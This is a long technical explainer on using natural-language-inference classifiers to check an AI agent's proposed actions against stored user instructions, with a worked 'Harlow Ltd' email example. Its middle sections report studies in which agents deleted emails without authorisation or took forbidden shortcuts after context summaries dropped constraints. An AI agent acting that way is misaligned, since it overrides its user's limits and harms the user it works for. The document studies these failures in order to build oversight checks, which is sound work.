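# Using natural language inference to test whether an agent's action contradicts an earlier user instruction

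## What natural language inference is and how it can check an agent

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. The reader takes the premise as true and judges the hypothesis against it. Researchers have worked on the task since the early 2000s, at first mostly under the name "recognising textual entailment", and largely to measure how well a program handles meaning.

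The same task can be used to check whether an AI agent has followed an earlier instruction from its user. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a user's goal. It acts through tool calls, in which the model writes the name of a function, such as `send_email`, and the values it needs, and the surrounding software runs the function. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so on a long job an instruction from the first day may have dropped out by the time it matters. A separate check stores the instruction elsewhere, then turns it into a premise and the agent's action into a hypothesis. If the two contradict each other, the action has probably broken the instruction. No published benchmark seems to test exactly this pairing, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

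### The three labels

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their crowd workers an example of each label. The premise is the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." It entails "There are animals outdoors", because anyone who accepts the caption would accept that too. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because it leaves open whether the dogs are puppies and whether there is a stick. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

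The label depends on the order of the two texts. If "There are animals outdoors" is the premise and the sentence about the two dogs is the hypothesis, the label becomes neutral, because the animals could be sheep.

### What a reader would conclude

None of these labels requires proof. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini organised the first shared competition on the task for the research network PASCAL, and their rules accept an inference that is very probable but not certain (*Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment*, 2005). One of their texts reports that a shootout in May 1993 killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair as an entailment, even though he could have been badly wounded in the shootout and died the following year. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* gives the usual wording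 of the standard, which is that a premise T entails a hypothesis H if, typically, "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true".

A premise logically implies a hypothesis if the premise cannot be true while the hypothesis is false. *Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, shows that using this as the definition of entailment would accept some inferences it should reject and reject others it should accept. A self-contradictory premise would entail everything, including claims about the capital of Texas. The definition would reject the step from "There are Algerians in Paris" to "There are Algerians in France", which depends on knowing where Paris is. It would also reject the step from "most of the passengers survived" to "some died", which nearly every reader takes, because the first sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. The paper's own definition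 asks whether a typical reader would be justified in inferring what the hypothesis states from what the premise states.

Contradiction is also defined loosely. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) defines it as two sentences being "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". The paper counts "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" as a contradiction, even though each could have sold a boat to the other.

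That verdict assumes that both sentences concern the same sale. Bowman and colleagues discuss a similar pair, in which a boat sinks in the Pacific in one sentence and in the Atlantic in the other. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking and are neutral if they describe different ones. Neither always assuming a shared event nor never assuming one works well in all cases. An annotator who never assumes a shared event will find contradictions only where a sentence makes a universal claim. An annotator who always assumes one must say that Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a statement that somebody had a sandwich for lunch.

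de Marneffe and colleagues took compatible noun phrases to refer to the same thing unless there was clear evidence otherwise. Their system also filtered out pairs about different events before looking for contradictions, so that the diameter of Pluto's moon would not clash with that of Titan. On one development set the filter raised precision, the share of flagged pairs that really were contradictions, from 55.1% to 61.9%. Recall, the share of real contradictions that the system found, stayed at about a third.

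This problem affects standing prohibitions less. "No email goes to anyone at Harlow Ltd" is a universal claim, so any email to anyone there contradicts it. But the two texts must still refer to the same Harlow and the same period, and a checker that gets either wrong will raise false alarms or miss violations.

### How people labelled the training data

Classifiers learn these conventions from large collections of labelled pairs. For the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), Bowman and colleagues showed workers a caption without its photo and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Workers therefore wrote each sentence to fit a given label. About 2,500 workers took part, and the corpus holds 570,152 pairs. Because both sentences in a pair referred to the same photo, it was mostly clear that they described the same event.

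For about a tenth of the pairs, four workers besides the sentence's writer also chose a label. A label became the "gold" label if at least three of the five people agreed on it, which happened for 98% of these pairs; all five agreed on 58%. Agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The higher agreement on contradiction is somewhat encouraging, because a check on an agent depends mainly on that label.

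Photo captions are very different from workplace instructions. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used much the same procedure to build the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI). Its 433,000 pairs have premises from ten genres, including government documents, fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations. This time, workers wrote about "the situation or event" in a line of text. Agreement was almost unchanged, with all five labels matching on 58.2% of the pairs that had extra labels.

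MultiNLI has more of the modal verbs and conditionals that matter for instructions. Modal verbs such as "should" and "can" appear in 28% of its development pairs, compared with under 1% in SNLI, and conditionals appear in 15%, compared with 4%. Of the MultiNLI pairs with a negation, 48% are contradictions, whereas an even split across the three labels would give a third. Williams and colleagues suspected that their baseline models were using negation as a cue. Prohibitions usually contain a "no" or a "not", so a classifier that relies on this cue could label a harmless action a contradiction because of the instruction's wording.

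### How a classifier reads a pair

An NLI classifier is a model, usually small by current standards, that takes the premise and hypothesis together as input and assigns a probability to each label. Many of these classifiers follow the design that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described in *BERT*. BERT is a neural network that first learns general patterns of language, mainly by filling in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled pairs, then adapts it to NLI.

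To classify a pair, the software joins the two texts into one sequence, with a classification marker at the front and a separator between them. It tags every token (a word or piece of a word) with a learned signal for which text it belongs to. In each layer of the network every token can draw on every other, so a name in the hypothesis can affect how the model represents "anyone" in the premise, and the reverse. At the last layer the model takes the vector of numbers at the classification marker, call it *C*, as its representation of the whole pair. Multiplying *C* by a learned table of weights *W*, with one row per label, gives three raw scores:

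z = C Wᵀ

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_entailment) + exp(z_neutral) + exp(z_contradiction)]

Some implementations are slightly more complex. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), for example, passes the marker's vector through two layers instead of one, but produces the same three outputs.

The larger BERT model has 340 million parameters and reached 86.7% accuracy on MultiNLI genres that were in its training data and 85.9% on genres that were not. Newer models, already trained, are easy to get from Hugging Face, a site that distributes models. One of them, *nli-deberta-v3-large*, was trained on both SNLI and MultiNLI and outputs a score for each label. The sample code for another, *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli*, converts such scores into percentages. These percentages measure how strongly the model favours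 each label, given the pairs it was trained on, not how likely the user is to object to the action.

A large language model can also produce these labels. The developer writes a prompt that explains the task and includes both texts, and the model generates an answer, which might be a single word or a paragraph of reasoning. *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses SNLI and MultiNLI to test large language models. A general model can also skip the labels and decide whether an action respects the user's instructions by comparing the original instruction with the raw tool call. A model used this way is a language-model judge. An NLI classifier is much narrower, since it only takes two texts and returns three numbers, without an explanation.

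An NLI classifier can match a large general model on a narrow task, at least in one comparison. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) compared automatic graders with people who had marked 3,000 model-written answers as matching or not matching a reference answer. An off-the-shelf classifier agreed with the people 83.6% of the time, as did OpenAI's GPT-4o. (The abstract gives a figure of 89.9%, which does not appear in the results table.) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller general model, agreed 56.2% of the time. However, the task was grading factual answers by their entailment score, and a classifier that does this well could still be poor at spotting contradictions between instructions and actions.

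### An early relative: Dialogue NLI

Earlier chatbots had a version of the agent problem. They would claim to be a lawyer in one reply and a doctor in the next, even when they had a persona, a short list of sentences about the character they were playing. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, treated this as an NLI problem by pairing each thing the chatbot might say with each persona sentence and checking for contradictions.

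They built a training set of 310,110 pairs. Annotators reduced each persona sentence to a short record of its main fact, such as the speaker having a pet dog, and an automatic matching step attached these records to chat utterances. Fixed rules then labeled two sentences with the same record as an entailment, and "like" and "dislike" for the same activity as a contradiction. This definition of contradiction was even looser than the one above, since it covered any two statements that the same persona would be unlikely to make.

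Their checker worked before the chatbot spoke. A dialogue model scored a set of candidate replies, and the NLI model compared each candidate with every persona sentence. The adjusted score was

new score = s_i − λ(s_1 − s_k)c_i

where s_i is the candidate's original score, s_1 and s_k are the scores of the candidates ranked first and k-th, and c_i is the classifier's highest confidence in a contradiction, or zero if it found none. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1 and k at 10, a top-ranked reply that the classifier was certain contradicted the persona dropped to tenth place.

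On test cases about what the character owned, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. For likes and dislikes it fell from 17.6% to 4.1%, and for personal attributes from 8.0% to 5.7%. Each test case deliberately included ten contradictory candidates, so these are not rates from ordinary chat. When people talked to the chatbot, the estimated share of contradictory utterances fell from 25% to 16%, but both figures are uncertain enough to make this improvement less secure. The dataset has remained in use, and *MoCoRP* (2025) describes later systems for persona consistency that build on NLI data of this kind.

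I would not, however, read this as showing that any NLI classifier will do. <br>

A classifier of an older design, trained on SNLI, scored 47.0% on the human-verified Dialogue NLI test set, where always guessing the most common label would score 35.0%. The same design trained on Dialogue NLI scored 90.0%. Welleck and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between captions and chat. Newer classifiers are trained on more varied data, but tool calls differ from both captions and chat. Persona sentences are also easier to work with than instructions because they already state facts. The method also assumes that any contradiction lies within a single pair of sentences.

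### The running example

Suppose a user writes to an agent on Monday, "Don't email anyone at Harlow Ltd until I've signed off on the quote." On Wednesday, before the user has signed off, the agent prepares a call to `send_email` with the recipient `j.reed@harlow.example`. This example is invented, and its label follows from the definitions above, not from running a model. The check has five stages.

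1. **Store.** On Monday the software saves the instruction outside the agent's context window, along with the condition that ends it. On Wednesday it looks the instruction up and finds no sign-off, so the instruction still applies.
2. **Restate.** A command is neither true nor false, so the software turns it into a compliance statement, a sentence that is true exactly when the agent obeys: "The agent sends no email to anyone at Harlow Ltd before the user signs off on the quote." This is the premise.
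3. **Describe.** The software turns the tool call into an action description: "The agent sends an email to J. Reed at Harlow Ltd before the user signs off on the quote." This is the hypothesis. The call itself contains only an address, so the employer's name and the missing sign-off have to come from somewhere else.
4. **Classify.** The NLI classifier reads the two sentences and returns its three probabilities. By definition the right label is contradiction, as both sentences cannot be true of the same agent, company and quote.
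5. **Decide.** If the probability of contradiction passes a threshold that the developer has chosen, the software treats the call as a likely violation. Since the email has not yet gone out, it can hold the call and ask the user whether to send it.

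## Storing the instruction and deciding whether it still applies

Before a classifier can check an action against a user's instruction, the software needs a reliable copy of the instruction and a way to tell whether it still applies. The agent's context window is a poor place to keep that copy. When a conversation nears the window's limit, many agents compact it by having a language model write a summary that replaces the history. These summaries focus on goals, progress and next steps, so they can omit a restriction on how to do the task even though the agent is still working on it.

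### What summaries leave out

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled an experiment on a February 2026 incident in which an alignment director at Meta told her agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete her emails. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to look through an inbox and suggest deletions, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent could list, read and delete emails. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to carry on, such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. They ran 100 sessions, combining 20 random seeds with five versions of that message.

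Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the runs. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The researchers then reran the second half from the same summaries and mailboxes, with the constraint restated in the user's first message, and the agent deleted emails in 13 runs.

The summary kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). Those two sessions are the best argument here for a separate check, because the agent had just read the instruction and deleted emails anyway. Perhaps it took "continue" as the permission it was waiting for.

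The inbox test covered only one task and one model, so Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 hand-written constraints into long chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions. The compaction methods they tried kept an average of 17% of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. For 126 real constraints taken from software bug reports and requests, no method kept more than 28.6%. Retention was much higher with shorter histories, at around 90% in tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens. Emphasis helped less. With one summariser, saying that a constraint was important and held for the rest of the session raised retention from 9.1% to 24.1%.

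In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction harms agents by dropping constraints or in some more general way, by deliberately leaving the constraints out of a summary. Five models worked on legitimate tasks with simulated tools, such as preparing to roll back a faulty software release, which needed the release owner's approval. Every task could be finished safely, but a forbidden shortcut was also available. The agents took an unauthorised action in none of 100 runs with the full history, none of 100 with a summary that kept the limits on their authority, and 87% of runs with a summary that omitted those limits.

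The 87% figure comes from four kinds of task chosen because they had produced many violations in earlier runs. Across all ten kinds in those earlier runs, the figure was 62%. The researchers removed the constraints on purpose, so neither figure measures how often a real summariser would lose them. The comparison does show that a summary is safe in these tasks if it includes the constraint. But in a separate study of 1,200 runs over six other kinds of task, agents that still had their constraints broke them in 9.3% of the runs where a forbidden action was available.

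### Instructions that stay in the conversation but stop working

A model can also stop following an instruction when the conversation hasn't been summarized. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials with 12 models on a scripted debugging session. Early on, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. At one of six points between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asked for a long incident report, and a program checked the report against the rules by matching text.

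Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time. The policy stayed in the context window, as the conversations reached only about 35,000 tokens.

Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade as a conversation grows while requirements persist. The evidence for this is narrow, despite the 4,416 trials. Results for individual rules are available for only four of the models, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rule at any length. Most of the decline came from the ban on bullet points. Mistral also slipped on a ban on code blocks, but the other three prohibitions held in at least 87% of trials at every length in all four models. Some requirements also failed to persist. Qwen 3.5 left out a compulsory closing marker in more than half of its reports. Required phrases also have an advantage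 because the model can copy them from its own earlier replies. Gamage acknowledges that the design cannot separate this effect from a real difference between the two kinds of rule. It is untested whether "don't email Harlow" would fade as "no bullet points" did.

Forgetting may not be the main problem. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a lasting constraint and tested them between 3 and 12 turns later. For each failure, they used a copy of the same conversation to ask the model to list its active instructions. In 70 of 79 failures, the model could restate the rule it had just broken. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the proportion was similar without it (27 of 32).

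The easiest way to use the stored copy is to show it to the agent again, which prevented many violations in the experiments above. A developer who stores instructions should probably do this whether or not a classifier also checks the actions. The classifier then serves to catch violations that the reminders miss, such as those in the 13 inbox sessions.

### Detecting a lasting instruction

The software first has to detect that a message contains an instruction worth storing. Wang and colleagues define their target as a requirement or preference that governs how the system does a task and remains in force until the user revises or revokes it or its scope runs out. Removing it would change which ways of doing the task are acceptable, but not the task itself. In Zhu and Yuan's example, "Find a Spanish restaurant" is a one-off request that is complete once the agent has found one, while "For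 the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants" is a standing instruction.

To detect such instructions, Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model. It checked each user message for lasting constraints and added any it found to a list, which the software then attached to the end of every summary. The list included between 90.3% and 95.1% of the inserted constraints, depending on the type of session. To test whether this changed behaviour, the researchers gave the downstream model a choice of two responses, only one of which respected the constraint. It chose the right one about 54% of the time with the summary alone, little better than guessing, and 93% to 96% with the list attached. Asking the summariser itself to look for constraints worked less well, keeping under 40% of them in long chats.

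Those detection rates are probably higher than a developer should expect. By default, the inserted constraints began with "For the rest of this session", which more or less announces that they are lasting. The user in the running example never says that the Harlow instruction is a standing one, and the software has to infer it from "until". The rates also leave out the opposite mistake, in which the software saves a one-off remark as a permanent rule. Suppose a user says, "Don't email Harlow about this, ring them." If the store keeps only the first half, the check will object to every email to Harlow from then on. (This example and the others about Harlow below are invented.)

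If the extractor reads only the user's messages, nobody can plant or cancel an instruction by writing it in a web page or email that the agent opens. But users often refer the agent to a document for their rules. In Gamage's trials, the user told the model to read the policy file, so such an extractor would have found none of the eight rules. One remedy is to let the extractor also read any document that the user has said is binding.

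### What to save

The store should keep the user's exact words. The software has to rewrite them before a classifier can use them, as the next section describes, and if the rewrite is wrong, the original is the only source for correcting it. The store should also keep any earlier message needed to understand the instruction. For example, "Same goes for Dunmore" can't be understood without the earlier instruction about Harlow.

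The wording alone does not settle whether an instruction covers a particular action. That takes a time and a scope. A record for the running example might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Don't email anyone at Harlow Ltd until I've signed off on the quote." |
| Given by and when | The user, Monday 09:14 |
| Actions covered | Sending email |
| People covered | Anyone at Harlow Ltd |
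| Ends when | The user signs off on the quote |
| Ended at | (empty) |

If *s* is the time when the user gave the instruction and *e* the time when it ended, then it is in force for an action at time *t* only if

s ≤ t < e

with *e* treated as infinitely late while the last field is empty. The scope fields then narrow the instruction to certain actions and people.

Filling in the end condition is the hard part. Some instructions carry a date, so the software only needs to check the clock. Others end with an event that software can observe, such as a colleague merging a piece of code. The Harlow instruction ends when the user makes a decision, which the software will learn of only if the user mentions it. Many instructions have no stated end. "Don't book anything with that airline" could apply to one trip or for the rest of the user's life. If an extractor guesses, it should record that it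 guessed, so that the agent can ask the user before relying on the guess.

### Finding the instructions that bear on an action

When the agent proposes an action, the software has to fetch the instructions that might forbid it. If the software misses the relevant instruction, the classifier never compares it with the action and so can't detect a contradiction.

One method filters by the fields in the record, so that a call to `send_email` retrieves every instruction about email. This is fast and easy to audit, but it depends on the extractor naming the right actions. For example, an agent may cause another system to email J. Reed by inviting him to a meeting through the calendar or sharing a document with him, without calling `send_email`.

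Another method is to compare meanings. An embedding model turns each instruction and each action into a list of numbers, and the software fetches the instructions whose numbers are closest to the action's. This handles changes of wording, but similarity in topic isn't the same as relevance. "Keep our prices confidential until the launch" may not be close to a call that uploads `q3_final.xlsx` to a shared folder, even if the file is a price list. Comparing meanings also doesn't take dates into account. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who says that he cycles to work every day and, months later, that he has broken his leg. A request for help with commuting resembles the first message much more than the second, so a system that retrieves by similarity may return the cycling and leave out the injury. Similarly, a search for instructions about Harlow could return the original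 ban without the message that lifted it.

No published test seems to measure how often either method misses a stored instruction that applies to an agent's action. For one user with a few dozen active instructions, it may be safest to skip retrieval and compare the action with all of them, much as Welleck and colleagues compared every candidate reply with every persona sentence. This creates more pairs to classify and more chances of a false alarm, which a later section covers. With thousands of instructions, a filter is necessary, and it should err towards letting through too many.

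### When the user changes their mind

A later message can supersede an instruction by cancelling it, replacing it or making an exception to it. A classifier that compares only the instruction and the action cannot detect this. If the user withdrew an instruction yesterday and the agent now takes an action that would have broken it, "contradiction" is the correct label for the two sentences, but it is wrong to conclude that the agent disobeyed. A more accurate classifier would not prevent this error, because it would assign the same label with more confidence.

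Outdated records also mislead the agent. Zhu and Yuan tested seven models on five short scenarios in which the user changed or revoked a rule partway through. Given only the conversation, the models followed the old rule in 1 of 35 cases. When the researchers inserted a reminder that still listed the old rule, the models followed it in 26 of 35. With a corrected reminder, they followed it in none. The test was small, but it suggests that a store that never removes anything can be worse than no store. Wang and colleagues' extractor only adds to its list, so a developer who adopted it would need to build the removal step.

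That step can treat the user's current requirements as a set *G*, as Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, do. Each message can change the set in three ways:

Add(g): G becomes G ∪ {g}

Delete(g): G becomes G \ {g}

Replace(g, g′): G becomes (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

Zhang and colleagues used these edits to build IntentFlux, a benchmark made from existing tasks in areas such as coding, maths, database queries and tool use. A simulated user states some requirements, later replaces or withdraws some of them, and ends up wanting exactly what the original task asked for, so the original grader can score the result. The researchers kept a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade.

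All eight models tested did much worse when they had to work out the final request from the conversation. They fully solved 57.6% to 64.0% of the 125 tasks when given them directly, but only 18.4% to 26.4% in the conversations with the most changes. Length alone does not explain the drop. In one comparison, the average score was 0.778 for tasks given directly, 0.734 in conversations padded with turns that changed nothing, and 0.469 in equally long conversations with real changes.

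In a preliminary run with a single model, the score on function-calling tasks, the closest to an agent's tool calls, rose slightly from 0.657 to 0.705 as the number of changes increased, while most other scores fell. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found similarly uneven results. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths problems when the request evolved over six steps, some of them revisions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86% to 84% on software engineering tasks.

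Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy that resembles a store of active instructions. After each message, a tracker updated the list of current requirements and removed any conclusions that depended on a withdrawn requirement. On conversations of medium difficulty, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.367 without help and 0.467 with the tracker. Two existing tools that summarise the history scored 0.354 and 0.392, so shortening the conversation did little by itself. But the tracker's gain may come from something simpler than the list, because it did not clearly outperform plain recaps that used as many model calls.

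With a perfectly correct list, the model scored 0.549, so the tracker's mistakes account for the drop to 0.467. Mistakes of this kind would also affect a contradiction check. Even with the perfect list, the model scored far below the 0.778 it reached on tasks given directly, perhaps because the old requirements were still in the conversation and misled it. An NLI classifier should have less of this problem, since its input is only one active instruction and one action.

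### Changes that nobody announces

The simulated users in IntentFlux state each change explicitly. Real users often leave changes to be inferred, and Chao and colleagues designed STALE to test that case. Their benchmark covers stored facts about a user rather than instructions, but the two go out of date in similar ways. In each scenario, a new message makes an old belief untenable given general knowledge, but no message says so. Sometimes both messages are about the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In other scenarios, a change in one part of the user's life affects another, as when a user who cycles breaks a leg.

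Experts checked the 400 scenarios, which are embedded in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario has three questions. The first directly asks whether the old belief still holds. The second assumes that it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle that the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as one for a weekly commuting plan, that the system can answer well only if it has accounted for the change. The best system answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so later ones may do better.

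An instruction can go stale when the reason behind it lapses. A user might say, "No meetings before ten, I do the school run," and a month later mention that the children now take the bus. Most people would suspect that the rule no longer applied, but few would book a nine o'clock meeting without asking. Software that infers such a change should be at least as careful and ask the user rather than delete the record, especially if the inference is right only about half the time.

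### The running example after the sign-off

On Wednesday evening the user writes, "Quote's fine, go ahead." On Thursday morning the agent again prepares an email to `j.reed@harlow.example`.

If the software has interpreted the message correctly, the record now has an end time of Wednesday evening. The instruction is therefore no longer in force on Thursday morning, so the software has no pair to give the classifier and the agent can send the email.

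Suppose instead that the software missed the message. It then builds the same premise and hypothesis as it did for Wednesday's email. Its record shows no sign-off, so the hypothesis still places the email "before the user signs off on the quote", and the right label is still contradiction. But the hypothesis is now false, and the software stops an email that the user has just asked for. It would make the same mistake if it had stored the instruction as "no emails to Harlow", without the condition.

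The software can also close the record too early. If the user had written, "The quote looks good, I'll check the shipping costs tonight," the software could mistake that for approval and let the email through. If it holds a permitted email, the user only needs a moment to approve it, but nobody can recall a price that has already reached the customer. The software should therefore leave the record open and ask the user when it is unclear whether a message ends an instruction.

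If the user had said on Tuesday, "Send Reed the brochure today," that would have allowed one email without lifting the ban on the others. The software should save this exception as a second record, linked to the ban, so that a search for either brings up both.

The software should never erase a record when closing it. On Friday, someone may ask whether the agent was allowed to send an email on Wednesday morning. The software can determine that the ban was still in force then only if the record still shows when the ban began and ended.

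## Turning a command into a statement that can be contradicted

An NLI classifier cannot properly take "Don't email anyone at Harlow Ltd until I've signed off on the quote" as its premise, because a command is neither true nor false. Someone who hears "Shut the door" can refuse, but can't sensibly reply "That's false."

### Jørgensen's dilemma

Jørgen Jørgensen described the general problem in the 1930s. Logicians call an inference valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, so a sentence that is neither true nor false, such as a command, should not be able to serve as a premise or conclusion. Yet people do seem to infer commands from other commands, as Hansen explains in *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* Vranas (2010), in *Imperatives, Logic of*, gives the example of a restaurant sign telling people not to enter unless they have a reservation and are properly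 dressed. If you tell a well-dressed stranger not to enter without a reservation, you can fairly say that this follows from the sign. Commands also seem to conflict, as "Enter" and "Don't enter" do, even though neither can be false.

One approach is to treat a command as an implicit statement, so that "Don't email Harlow" means "I command you not to email Harlow", which is true if the speaker is serious. Hansen objects that every serious command would then be true, so any serious command would follow from any other.

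A more successful reply leaves the command without a truth value and pairs it with a sentence that has one. The philosopher Walter Dubislav called this a "trick" in which we imagine the state of affairs that the person giving the order wants, describe it, and reason about the description. Hansen finds almost universal agreement on the underlying principle, which he names after Weinberger: every command has a corresponding descriptive sentence that is true if the addressee satisfies the command and false if the addressee violates it. Without such a sentence, nobody could tell what the command required or whether anyone had done it.

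The compliance statement is that sentence. A check on an agent needs only this principle, so its developer doesn't have to resolve the rest of the dilemma. Hansen argues that no command follows from another, and he points out that accepting the principle does not commit anyone to the view that some do.

Translating a command into a compliance statement turns it into a description. When a description doesn't match the world, the fault is normally in the description. But when the compliance statement is false, the software treats the agent's action as the fault, as it would be if judged against the original command.

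### Why reporting the command fails

The easiest way to turn a command into a true-or-false sentence is to report it: "The user told the agent not to email anyone at Harlow Ltd." But this report doesn't contradict "The agent emailed J. Reed at Harlow Ltd", because both sentences are true whenever the agent disobeys. The strict label is therefore neutral. The looser definition from de Marneffe and colleagues, which requires only that two sentences be "extremely unlikely" to both be true, gives the same result because disobedience isn't that unlikely. A denial that the user ever gave the order would contradict the report.

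"The agent must not email anyone at Harlow Ltd" has the same defect. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, "*p* is obligatory" does not imply *p*. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, give the example of a driver who is obliged to pay a parking fine but doesn't. They encode an obligation in a logic program as a constraint that rules out every situation in which *p* does not hold. "The agent sends no email to anyone at Harlow Ltd before the user signs off on the quote" works in much the same way, because it is false whenever the agent disobeys.

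A real classifier that treats negation as a cue might still label the reported command a contradiction, which would be the right verdict for a bad reason. The same habit could lead it to find a contradiction between "The user told the agent not to worry about emailing Harlow" and "The agent emailed Harlow". (This pair is invented, as are the instructions in the table below.)

### Rules for rewriting

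Hansen quotes a simple method from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, which is to keep the exact words of the command and put them in the indicative mood. "Don't email Harlow" becomes "The agent doesn't email Harlow," though longer instructions need more care.

| Kind | Instruction | Compliance statement | Action that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | "Don't share the price list." | The agent shares the price list with nobody. | The agent sends the price list to a supplier. |
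| Requirement | "Copy Dana into your emails to the client." | Every email that the agent sends to the client also goes to Dana. | The agent emails the client without copying in Dana. |
| "Until" | "Don't email anyone at Harlow Ltd until I've signed off on the quote." | The agent sends no email to anyone at Harlow Ltd before the user signs off on the quote. | The agent emails J. Reed at Harlow Ltd before the user signs off on the quote. |
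| "Unless" | "Don't book a hotel over £150 a night unless I approve it." | The agent books no hotel over £150 a night without the user's approval. | The agent books a room at £180 a night without the user's approval. |
| Preference | "I'd rather go by train." | The agent books the user's journeys by train. | The agent books the user a flight. |
| Permission | "You can use my card for lunch." | None | None |

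When the command is a prohibition, words such as "nobody" and "no email" make the statement apply to every case, whereas "The agent does not share the price list" could describe a single occasion.

The requirement in the table applies to every email, so one email can break it. Other requirements are met by doing something once. "Send the report by Friday" becomes "The agent sends the report by the end of Friday", and almost nothing the agent does on Wednesday could contradict that. The software has to wait for the deadline and then test the requirement against a statement that no report went out.

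An instruction with "until" applies only before the event it names. Rewriting the Harlow instruction as "The agent emails Harlow after the user signs off" would turn a ban on emailing before sign-off into an order to email afterward.

Conditions raise a subtler question, which is whether someone obeys a conditional instruction when its condition never arises. In Vranas's example, "If it rains, run", the addressee satisfies the instruction by running in the rain and violates it by not running in the rain. If it stays dry, the addressee does neither, and Vranas calls the instruction "avoided". He models an instruction as a pair of statements ⟨S, V⟩, one for satisfaction and one for violation:

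S = it rains and you run

V = it rains and you do not run

A compliance statement C that serves to detect violations has to be false exactly when V is true:

C = not V = either it does not rain or you run

The compliance statement C is true on a dry day, although nobody has run. Some philosophers would count that as satisfying the instruction, and C follows their convention. This convention doesn't affect which actions the check flags. It matters only if someone treats a true compliance statement as evidence that the agent did what the user asked.

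Preferences make it harder to decide how the software should respond to a contradiction. Booking a flight contradicts the train statement, but the user never ruled flights out, and the trains may be full. It is probably better to keep the statement simple and mark the record as a preference, so that the software responds to a contradiction by asking the user instead of blocking the booking. A more tolerant statement, such as "The agent books a train if a reasonable one exists", would require the classifier to judge what is reasonable.

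### Why a permission has no violating action

If the user says, "You can use my card for lunch," the agent does nothing wrong whether or not it uses the card. In Vranas's notation, the violation proposition V is impossible. The only statement that holds in both cases is something like "The agent uses the card for lunch or does not", which no action can contradict. Rewriting the permission as "The agent uses the user's card for lunch" would invent a requirement, and the software would then flag a contradiction if the agent paid some other way.

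Deontic logic defines a permission as the absence of a prohibition. With O for "it is obligatory that" and P for "it is permitted that":

P(A) = ¬O(¬A)

A permission can therefore conflict with another rule but never with an action. The software should use a permission only to update the store, by ending a ban or recording an exception to it.

Some sentences that look like permissions also contain a prohibition. "You can spend up to £50" normally means the agent spends no more than £50, and a payment of £80 contradicts that. It is less clear whether "You can use my card for lunch" rules out using it for dinner, so the software should ask the user.

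### Ross's paradox

Dubislav also used his trick to derive new commands. By his convention, one command follows from another if its descriptive sentence follows from the other's. From "Thou shalt not kill" he derived "Cain shalt not kill Abel". Similarly, the ban on emailing anyone at Harlow implies a ban on emailing J. Reed. A developer might be tempted to have the software derive and store such instructions.

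In 1941 the philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that, by Dubislav's convention, the command to post a letter implies a command to post it or burn it. This follows because "A or B" is true whenever A is, so "You post the letter" entails "You post the letter or burn it". The result is odd because the second command seems to give the recipient a choice that the first did not.

Hansen describes a worse result, which he credits to Weinberger. Suppose the postal workers are on strike, so the letter cannot be posted. Someone under orders to post the letter or burn it then ought to burn it. But the person who gave the original order never mentioned burning, and the same argument would work with "go to the zoo" in place of "burn it".

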